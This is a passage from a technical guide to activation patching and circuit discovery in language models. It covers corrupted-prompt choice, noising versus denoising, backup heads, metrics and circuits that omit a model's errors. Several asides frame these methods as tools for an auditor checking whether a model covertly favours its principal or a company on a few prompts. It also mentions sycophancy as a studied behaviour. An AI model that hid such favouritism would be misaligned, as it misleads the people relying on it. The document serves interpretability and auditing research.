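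The strongest evidence comes from a repair experiment. The S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers which name to avoid, so restoring them should also restore the name movers' attention. Recovery was 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after noise, when the name movers' attention remained abnormal. If noise had only removed the information about the repetition, putting it back should have been enough. Zhang and Nanda think the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

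They call the evidence tentative, and all of it comes from one task in one small model. Still, they recommend swapping words, and using noise only if no suitable word exists or the tokens don't line up.

### Which word to corrupt

All of these IOI experiments corrupted the second "John", and they found at most one of the three name mover heads. Every combination of corruption method and metric missed heads 9.6 and 10.0, even though these heads write the answer.

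Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", either by adding noise or by substituting random names. They found all three name movers with five of the six combinations. With the sixth, random names with probability as the metric, they found only head 9.9. They found no other helpful heads with any combination, not even the S-inhibition heads, three of which had shown up in the earlier experiment.

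The reason is probably that the corrupted sentence, for example "Alice and Bob went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", no longer contains "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head may direct the name movers to the second name, but they will then copy "Bob". Only the output of a name mover can bring "Mary" back. If the researcher changes just the second "John", both candidates are still in the sentence, and the model only needs information about which one to avoid. The heads that carry this information to all the name movers then have a large effect, and most individual name movers fall below the threshold.

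So a researcher would have missed most of the heads that copy the name by running only the first experiment, and the heads that select it by running only the second, even though both experiments followed the recommended procedure and swapped in ordinary names.

### Practical rules and their limits

The basic rule is to match the prompts token by token. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses prompt pairs that differ only by a small change to the instruction. The change reverses the right answer, and the two instructions stay aligned in tokens. The prompts also contain all the facts needed for the answer, to keep the model's stored knowledge from interfering.

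Requiring both prompts to have the same number of tokens restricts what a researcher can study. Zhang and Nanda could pair the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple because the two sentences happen to have the same number of tokens. For their arithmetic experiments, they had to avoid large numbers, which GPT-J splits into several tokens. The Italian sentence about the Colosseum almost certainly doesn't meet the requirement, so patching it position by position would require another way to align the two prompts.

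Researchers have tried several ways to handle prompts of different lengths. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) holds the model's response fixed and counts positions within it, so the prompts can differ in length. Patching two groups of response tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference in one model and 19.3% in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead uses a language model to divide prompts into labelled spans, which the software can match even if their lengths differ. The software discards formally invalid divisions, but those that are valid and still wrong stay in the data because the researchers found no general way to filter them out automatically.

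Heimersheim and Nanda's second rule is to use narrow contrasts for exploring and wide ones for confirming. A small change between prompts helps identify what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, a researcher should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle while patching all the components outside it. Otherwise, some of those components receive the same values as before and still contribute to the output. The test then attributes their contribution to the circuit, as happened with the letter positions in the X-Proportion model.

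Contrasting prompts can differ too much from the target prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, fixed and varied only the contrasting ones. The target prompts for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the resulting intervention had no effect on sycophancy. The method couldn't separate features of sycophancy from features of multiple-choice questions.

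The third rule is to test several sets of prompts, and the evidence for it has become stronger since Heimersheim and Nanda's guide. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four standard tasks, including IOI, by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model has to predict what a given box contains. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

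Pooling the variants doesn't solve this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions in equal parts and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms, which couldn't be seen from its high scores. It therefore makes sense to report results for each prompt set separately before averaging them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes more pessimistically from similar results that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the task can have unlimited phrasings.

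*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models recognise repeated sequences, provides some evidence to the contrary. It compared four ways of corrupting the input and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. This is compatible with the IOI results if all four corruptions destroyed the same property, the repetition, in different ways. Corrupting a different name in an IOI sentence, by contrast, changes which property the experiment traces.

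### Why the contrast can't be a default

A library can have a default for the layer to patch or the number of prompts to average over, but the choice of corrupted prompt depends on what the user wants to find out. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" doesn't show whether the user cares about the language, the landmark or the kind of fact. When users choose the corrupted prompt, they state a hypothesis about which difference matters, and an auditor testing a model's loyalty would have to do the same.

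Benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing the corrupted prompt for everyone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, supplies a fixed counterfactual for each example, such as the same multiple-choice question with the answers in a different order. The paper's reason is that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". A fixed counterfactual is sensible for ranking methods on known tasks, but it doesn't help a user with a new question.

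### Generating contrasts automatically

Templates or a language model could write the corrupted prompts. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue that circuit discovery has been largely confined to a few standard tasks because prompt pairs take work to construct. Their library takes the user's own examples, generates the corrupted halves from a template, and aligns and validates the pairs. If no sensible corrupted prompt exists, the library can switch to methods that need only clean prompts. Switching to them avoids the choice of a corrupted prompt, but the user loses the control that a contrast provides over what the experiment traces.

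Other researchers have automated the same steps for particular projects. The algorithm in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates a logic problem with worked examples, corrupts it, and keeps the pair only if both versions have the same structure. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, uses the language model Kimi-K3 to rewrite chosen parts of questions and then verify the results.

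All of this saves a lot of labour and probably prevents many alignment errors. But a person still chooses the contrast before the software generates many examples of it. The logic algorithm takes the type of corruption as an input, and the abstention researchers specified which part of each question to flip.

AI agents can choose the contrast themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a task and a known circuit, and asked it to explain each component. The agent wrote its own prompt pairs for patching. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to find out whether an IOI head responds only to giving, which is the kind of question a human researcher would ask.

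The agent's explanations nevertheless matched the published ones about as well as those of a simpler system, which received results from ten randomly chosen counterfactuals and wrote its explanation in one pass. The agent's prompts may still have been useful, because the random counterfactuals came from datasets that human experts had designed, so the simpler system also benefited from expert contrasts. Claude could also recite the IOI circuit from memory, and Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers doesn't measure the quality of the investigation.

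In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), human raters judged, on a scale from 0 to 2, whether an agent's proposed experiment would test its hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.24. The same three models averaged 1.94 for basing their hypotheses on what they had observed, so designing the test was the harder part. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the component at the spam words and ablate one neuron, which wouldn't test the claim about combining. A suitable contrast would have changed the earlier words and kept the current one. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

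The best case for automation comes from work that edits prompts without any patching. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline in which one model reads another's responses, flags something unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. The investigating model renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, and the error fell to 1 in 30. No person had suggested that the names were the problem. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

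An edit like this would make a good corrupted prompt for patching because it is small and the agent has already confirmed that it changes the behaviour. A search can therefore propose a contrast that a fixed default can't supply, provided the behaviour is visible in the responses and someone or something has flagged it. The user still has to read both prompts to know what a patching result would mean.

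Some proposed edits will also be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues used language models as judges to filter out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shifted with any small rewording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second problem matters. Paraphrasing 919 medical questions altered a model's answer 14.1% of the time. Changing the patient's gender altered it 14.9% of the time, which would look like bias without the paraphrase comparison, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

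Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens, and they released a software package that does this. When they applied the method to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect beyond that of rewording. The method did detect a real gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies. The same control could be added to patching, although the paraphrases would also have to match in length or be aligned in some way. If patching from a paraphrase moves the output as much as patching from the corrupted prompt, the component may be responding to the wording, and the user has no grounds yet for linking it to the property they meant to change.

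## Choosing the direction of the patch, and reading redundant components

A researcher with a clean and a corrupted prompt can patch in either direction. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour when everything else is intact.

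The two patching directions are different tests, because the rest of the model is in a different state in each and a component's effect can depend on that state. A component can therefore pass either test and fail the other, so reversing the sign of one result may not give the other.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1, while in an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

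| | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | A=0, B=1, so C=0 and the behaviour breaks | A=0, B=1, so C=1 and nothing changes |
| Denoising A alone | A=1, B=0, so C=0 and nothing changes | A=1, B=0, so C=1 and the behaviour returns |
| What noising finds | A, B and C | C |
| What denoising finds | C | A, B and C |

B behaves like A, and patching C always changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where they mean "noising" in their passage on the OR circuit, so deriving the result is safer than copying it. In a transformer, an AND circuit can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR circuit when several heads do the same job in parallel.

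If either of two heads is enough to make a model favour one company, an auditor who noises one head at a time will find neither. An automatic search that discards components as it goes will find only one. If it starts by noising A in an OR circuit of A and B, the output doesn't change, so it discards A. B is now indispensable, so the search keeps it. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Either resulting circuit would look perfectly faithful despite being incomplete.

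Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note that most circuit-discovery methods use noising. They propose running both noising and denoising, then sorting connections by which method finds them. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. If both find a connection, its contribution adds to the others. They checked the sorting on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for additive gates, removing two did much more than removing one.

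The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections, since otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group. The combined circuits were no more faithful than those from noising alone, which makes sense because one branch of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour. But Chen and colleagues found that deleting a combined circuit from the model did more damage than deleting a noising-only circuit, so the combined circuit contained more of the mechanism.

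A user who relies on TransformerLens' ready-made patching functions runs only denoising, and can miss the inputs to an AND gate.

### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

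Noising shows that both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head delivers "Nobel" to the neuron, but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run. A high denoising score for a late component is therefore no evidence that earlier ones are unimportant.

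The contrast between the prompts also matters. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough, because the neuron already has "Peace". This is one reason to explore with narrow contrasts. Heimersheim and Nanda find that denoising typically has low sensitivity and noising high sensitivity, and a narrow contrast reduces both problems.

To find out which component uses "Peace", the researcher needs path patching, which changes a component's output for only one chosen receiver. Denoising two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores "Prize". When noising, the researcher has to leave both of these paths clean, along with the path from the head to the neuron. Denoising doesn't require patching that third path because the restored head already passes its output to the neuron.

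Direction also affects tests of whole circuits. If someone wrongly claimed that the neuron was the entire circuit, copying its clean activation into the corrupted run would still recover "Prize" completely. Noising everything outside the proposed circuit would expose the mistake, because the neuron would then have to compute its output from random words. Miller and colleagues point out more generally that patching clean activations into a corrupted run lets information travel along connections outside the circuit. Noising all those connections prevents this.

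### Backup components and the Hydra effect

The best-known OR-like structure in a real model is in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads did more of the copying, and they called these backup name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

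Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and backups restore 70% of that when the head is ablated. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, the same as ablating a head that adds 0.6 and has no backup.

The figure of 70% comes from McGrath and colleagues, who named the phenomenon the Hydra effect. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn and compared two quantities:

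- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- The **total effect** is how far that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets all later layers react.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. The compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

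Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down, and pushed less when the answer had less support. At layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from these MLP layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

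Using 70% as a correction factor would be a mistake. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablations of individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair occurred in all of them, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

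Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scaling factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or holding the scaling factor at its original value.

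### Whether backups are dormant

An ablation effect of 0.6 can also arise when no other component replaces the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that reads the result and subtracts 0.7*x*. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3*x*, which is 0.6 when *x* = 2.0. This is all the pair contributed, so the ablation correctly measures what the model lost. The result looks like repair only when compared with the early component's direct effect of 2.0.

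This explains part of the IOI result. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally suppress the name that the name movers promote. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already present. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their values on one statement to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion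 to it.

Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 showed proportional responses, and 52 of those contributed more as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, and all seven contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened.

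This is decent evidence against a switch, at least for true-or-false questions, but weaker evidence against backups. Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a "counterweight" covers any component whose contribution rises as the signal falls, even one that helps the answer throughout. The IOI backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. Both results would fit heads that always do some of the copying and do more when the name movers do less.

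The dispute matters in practice because only components that are active in the intact model leave traces there. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant component from an irrelevant one.

### Components that lower performance

Heads like 10.7 and 11.10 also make a circuit's faithfulness hard to score. Noising such a negative component improves the model's performance on the task, so a search that looks for helpful components tends to leave it out. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 8.0 in total and the negative heads −4.0, so the full model has a logit difference of 4.0:

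| Circuit | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the heads | 4.0 | 100% |
| All the helpful heads, no negative ones | 8.0 | 200% |
| Half of the helpful contribution, no negative heads | 4.0 | 100% |

The last row is the most misleading, because the score is perfect even though the circuit is missing most of the mechanism. A user who sees a score above 100% can at least tell that something is wrong.

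Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence as the metric because it penalises any departure from the full model's output, upward or downward. It also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Probability is a poor metric for finding negative components by denoising, because the correct answer's probability is often near zero in the corrupted run and has little room to fall.

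### A theorem on patching and ablation

If no component reacted to changes in any other, there would be no self-repair, and one might expect patching and ablation to agree. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they can still disagree. The proof concerns an idealised model with four assumptions:

1. The output is a sum of a base computation and several components' contributions, each of which is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength that varies with the prompt.
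2. These directions span only a few dimensions. (The proofs don't depend on this.)
3. Removing a component leaves the base computation unchanged, and the other contributions stay as they were.
4. The model's decision depends on whether a linear score is positive or negative.

The score can then be written as

$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of component $i$ on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is the effect of one unit of strength on the score, and $c(x)$ is everything else. Take a prompt $A$ with a positive score and a prompt $B$ with a negative one. Patching component $i$ from $A$ into $B$ changes the score of $B$ by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$. Ablating it changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. Patching thus measures the difference between the prompts, ablation measures the component's level on one of them, and neither number limits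 the other.

Khemais' construction works for two or more components. With three components, each has a strength of 1 on $A$ and −0.5 on $B$, every $\beta_i$ is 1, and $c$ is 0.5 on both prompts. The score is 3.5 on $A$ and −1 on $B$.

| Intervention on $B$ | Change | New score | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch any one component from $A$ | +1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate any one component | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
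| Ablate all three | +1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one component flips the decision, so each is sufficient, but ablating any one doesn't, so none is necessary. Replacing one component's strength with its average over the two prompts, 0.25, would change the score by only 0.75, so mean ablation wouldn't flip the decision either. In the theorem, "ablation" means editing the weights, but for a single component, the corresponding edit to its activation gives the same result.

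The theorem shows that this pattern is possible, but not how common it is in language models. Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values by key, with a marker indicating whether the key was written plainly or in code. In one of them, patching a single MLP output between the two formats flipped the answer 85% of the time. With the weights behind that output ablated, the model still answered 57% of the inputs correctly. The two methods disagree here, but the ablation did a lot of damage, and the test involved one component rather than several redundant ones.

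The third assumption is the least realistic. An MLP's input includes the output of the heads in its own layer, so ablating a head usually changes the MLP's output too. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the idealised model's predictions were less accurate when this interaction was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Telling the patterns apart

A researcher who has run both directions can narrow down the possibilities, and ablating components together then separates most of them.

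| Pattern | Noising one component | Denoising one component | Ablating two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed (AND) | Large drop | Little or no recovery | Hardly worse than ablating one |
| Redundant (OR) | Little or no drop | Large recovery | Much worse than the sum of the two |
| Additive | Partial drop | Partial recovery | About the sum of the two |
| Negative | Performance improves | Performance gets worse | Depends on the partner |

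Trying every group is impractical, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads. Gong and colleagues instead ablate a set of components that the researcher already considers important, repeat the sweep over the remaining heads, and rank them by how much their effect has grown. In the IOI circuit, this ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Comparing each head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation reached 97%, but requires knowing the right and wrong answers.

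Results outside this well-studied circuit were weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measurement of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to supply the first set of components, so the method can only extend a partial circuit.

Path patching helps when a component's direct and total effects differ. The researcher measures the direct effect by patching only the path from the component to the output, and the total effect by patching the component for all its receivers. A total effect much smaller than the direct effect suggests backups, suppression or LayerNorm. Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look identical when the researcher patches whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens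 or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

To confirm a suspected backup, the researcher can ablate the main component while holding the backup's output at its original value. If the backup was compensating, performance should fall further. For the eight documented IOI backups, this lowered the logit difference by another 0.57.

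A large disturbance might provoke such changes regardless of what the ablated component did, so the test needs a control of similar size. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Ablating these sets didn't expose the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to an image model, using replacement activations that keep the size of the disturbance but remove its relation to what the block computed. There too, compensation depended on the content of the ablated block rather than on the size of the disturbance.

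## Choosing the metric, and trusting fast estimates

A patched run produces about 50,000 logits, which the researcher has to reduce to one number before calling a recovery large or small. On large models, researchers often save time by estimating each patch's effect from gradients instead of running the patch.

### Five metrics

In the formulas below, $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is the rival answer, $l$ is a logit and $p$ is a probability.

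| Metric | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $l_r - l_{r'}$ | Improves when a patch merely damages the rival answer |
| Log probability | $\ln p_r$ | Levels off once the model is confident |
| Probability | $p_r$ | Depends heavily on the starting point, and cannot fall below zero |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $r$ ranks first | Misses every change that leaves the top answer the same |
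| KL divergence | $\sum_i p_i^{\text{clean}} \ln (p_i^{\text{clean}} / p_i^{\text{patched}})$ | Includes changes that have nothing to do with the task |

Unlike the logit difference, probability and log probability also rise when a component promotes names in general. Both can rise because the logit for "Mary" went up or because the logit for another leading answer went down, and these two changes may involve different mechanisms.

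The same change can get very different scores. If only two answers are possible and their logit difference is $d$, the probability of the right one is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Here is what happens when a patch adds 2 to the logit difference:

| Logit difference | Change in log probability | Change in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | +1.98 | +1.55 points | Still wrong |
| −1 to 1 | +1.00 | +46.2 points | Becomes right |
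| 4 to 6 | +0.02 | +1.55 points | Still right |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it matches the way contributions add up in the residual stream. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other components, but whether it can add 20 percentage points of probability depends on their combined contribution. The match is only approximate because of the final rescaling step.

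In one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city, several metrics follow different curves across the layers. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and then stops changing. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone who saw only one of these curves could easily misidentify the decisive layer.

Accuracy is especially poor at measuring partial effects. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5 and each of three heads can add 1. Patching any one head leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, although patching all three would fix it. If the corrupted run had started at −0.5, patching any one head would fix the answer, and that head would appear to be all that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy reasonable for confirming that a finished circuit gets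 the answer right. For exploring, they advise computing many metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

### A broken model can score 50%

The logit difference has one serious failure. Suppose it is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name. The logit difference is then 0, and the recovery is

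$$\frac{0 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.5$$

A patch can seem to restore half the behaviour even if all it does is set every logit to zero. Nanda gives this extreme case in *Attribution Patching*, a post that introduced a faster approximation to patching. It happens in the IOI task whenever the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, because the clean and corrupted runs then have roughly opposite logit differences, and zero is about halfway between them.

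Looking at the two answers separately usually exposes the problem. Say the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 4% and "John" 80%:

| Patched run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference | Log probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4% | 80% | −3 | −3.2 |
| Real partial restoration | 42% | 42% | 0 | −0.9 |
| Broken model, all tokens equally likely | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0 | −10.8 |

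The log probability rises in the real case and falls in the broken one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore list log probability as free of this false positive, but it can still produce one. Nanda's post describes a corrupted run in which "Rome" has a logit of 100 and every other token has 0. Lowering the "Rome" logit to 0 greatly raises the probability of "Paris" and every other token. Nanda suggests comparing "Paris" with a third city such as "Berlin". That comparison would show no change here because both logits stay at 0.

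### What probability does to published results

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the metric matters for the claim that language models retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject. Kevin Meng and colleagues had made this claim using noise for corruption and probability as the metric. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by that at the middle subject tokens.

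| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly dominates when the metric is probability. When the metric is logit difference, it barely leads after a swap and comes second after noise. The likely reason is that probability magnifies the effect of patches that bring the right answer close to the top and shrinks the effect of the rest, so a moderate lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. Much of the apparent concentration at the last token came from the metric, though this doesn't refute the claim about that token.

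Probability leaves little room to detect components that work against the right answer, such as the two negative heads in the IOI circuit. After the swap, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations came to −0.027, which meant a patch had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to pass. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed.

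They then replaced all three name positions with unrelated names. This stronger corruption lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005 and made probability a worse metric. Using probability, they now missed both negative heads, which they still found using logit difference.

### Averaging over prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda expect the metric to matter less when a researcher is confirming a circuit, because the answer should be close to yes or no and all metrics should agree. In practice, though, even the order of two arithmetic steps can change a circuit's score.

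Let $F(x)$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $M(x)$ the full model's. Miller and colleagues compare two ways to turn these into a percentage:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} \times 100 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right] \times 100$$

Suppose a full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.6 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's gives 4.6/4.1, or 112%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 1,000%, which average 545%. The second prompt dominates that average because the full model gives the two answers nearly equal logits, so we divide by a number close to zero.

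When Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit, they averaged across prompts before computing the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave the same circuit substantially higher scores. Averaging first is more stable, but it hides how much prompts differ. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Because very high and very low scores can cancel out, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

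The percentage is even harder to interpret when the full model gets the answer wrong. If the full model has a logit difference of −0.5 and the circuit has +3, the score is −600%, even though the circuit chose the right name. This counts as a failure if the circuit is supposed to explain the model, but not if it is only supposed to do the task.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that a circuit should explain the model, including its mistakes. They sorted IOI prompts by whether GPT-2 small preferred the right name and measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model in each group. The model was wrong on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

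They tested Wang's circuit and three that algorithms had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG scores them with gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep through training. A fully ablated model and the intact one differ in average logit difference, and the faithfulness column shows how much of that gap the circuit closes. All the results below use mean ablation.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
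|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. These circuits reproduce fewer than half, because they mostly give the right answer where the model fails. This barely affects the average, since the model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts. The problem remained even though all three algorithms used KL divergence to match the model's full output distribution.

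Circuits might reproduce the model's errors less often because those errors are close calls that any small disturbance would reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. For one Llama circuit on school science questions, close calls could explain the gap. The circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the equally close correct answers. In the IOI task, however, all the circuits in the table still reproduced errors less often than equally close correct answers.

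Another possibility is that the algorithms were run on too few errors. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Restoring parts of the model that Wang's circuit had left out worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, each at a particular position, that would bring the errors back, and added 63 to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Adding random heads of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

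Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched to the right name when these heads received information for "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". A researcher would not expect the object to affect the choice between two names, and the average logit difference gave no reason to check.

An auditor could run into the same problem with a model that favours its principal on only a few prompts. A circuit for the ordinary task can have a faithfulness of 0.95 and still omit whatever produces those answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and wrong, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. To do this, the auditor must know which answers are errors, which is easy in the IOI task but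 may be the hardest part of a loyalty audit.

### Attribution patching

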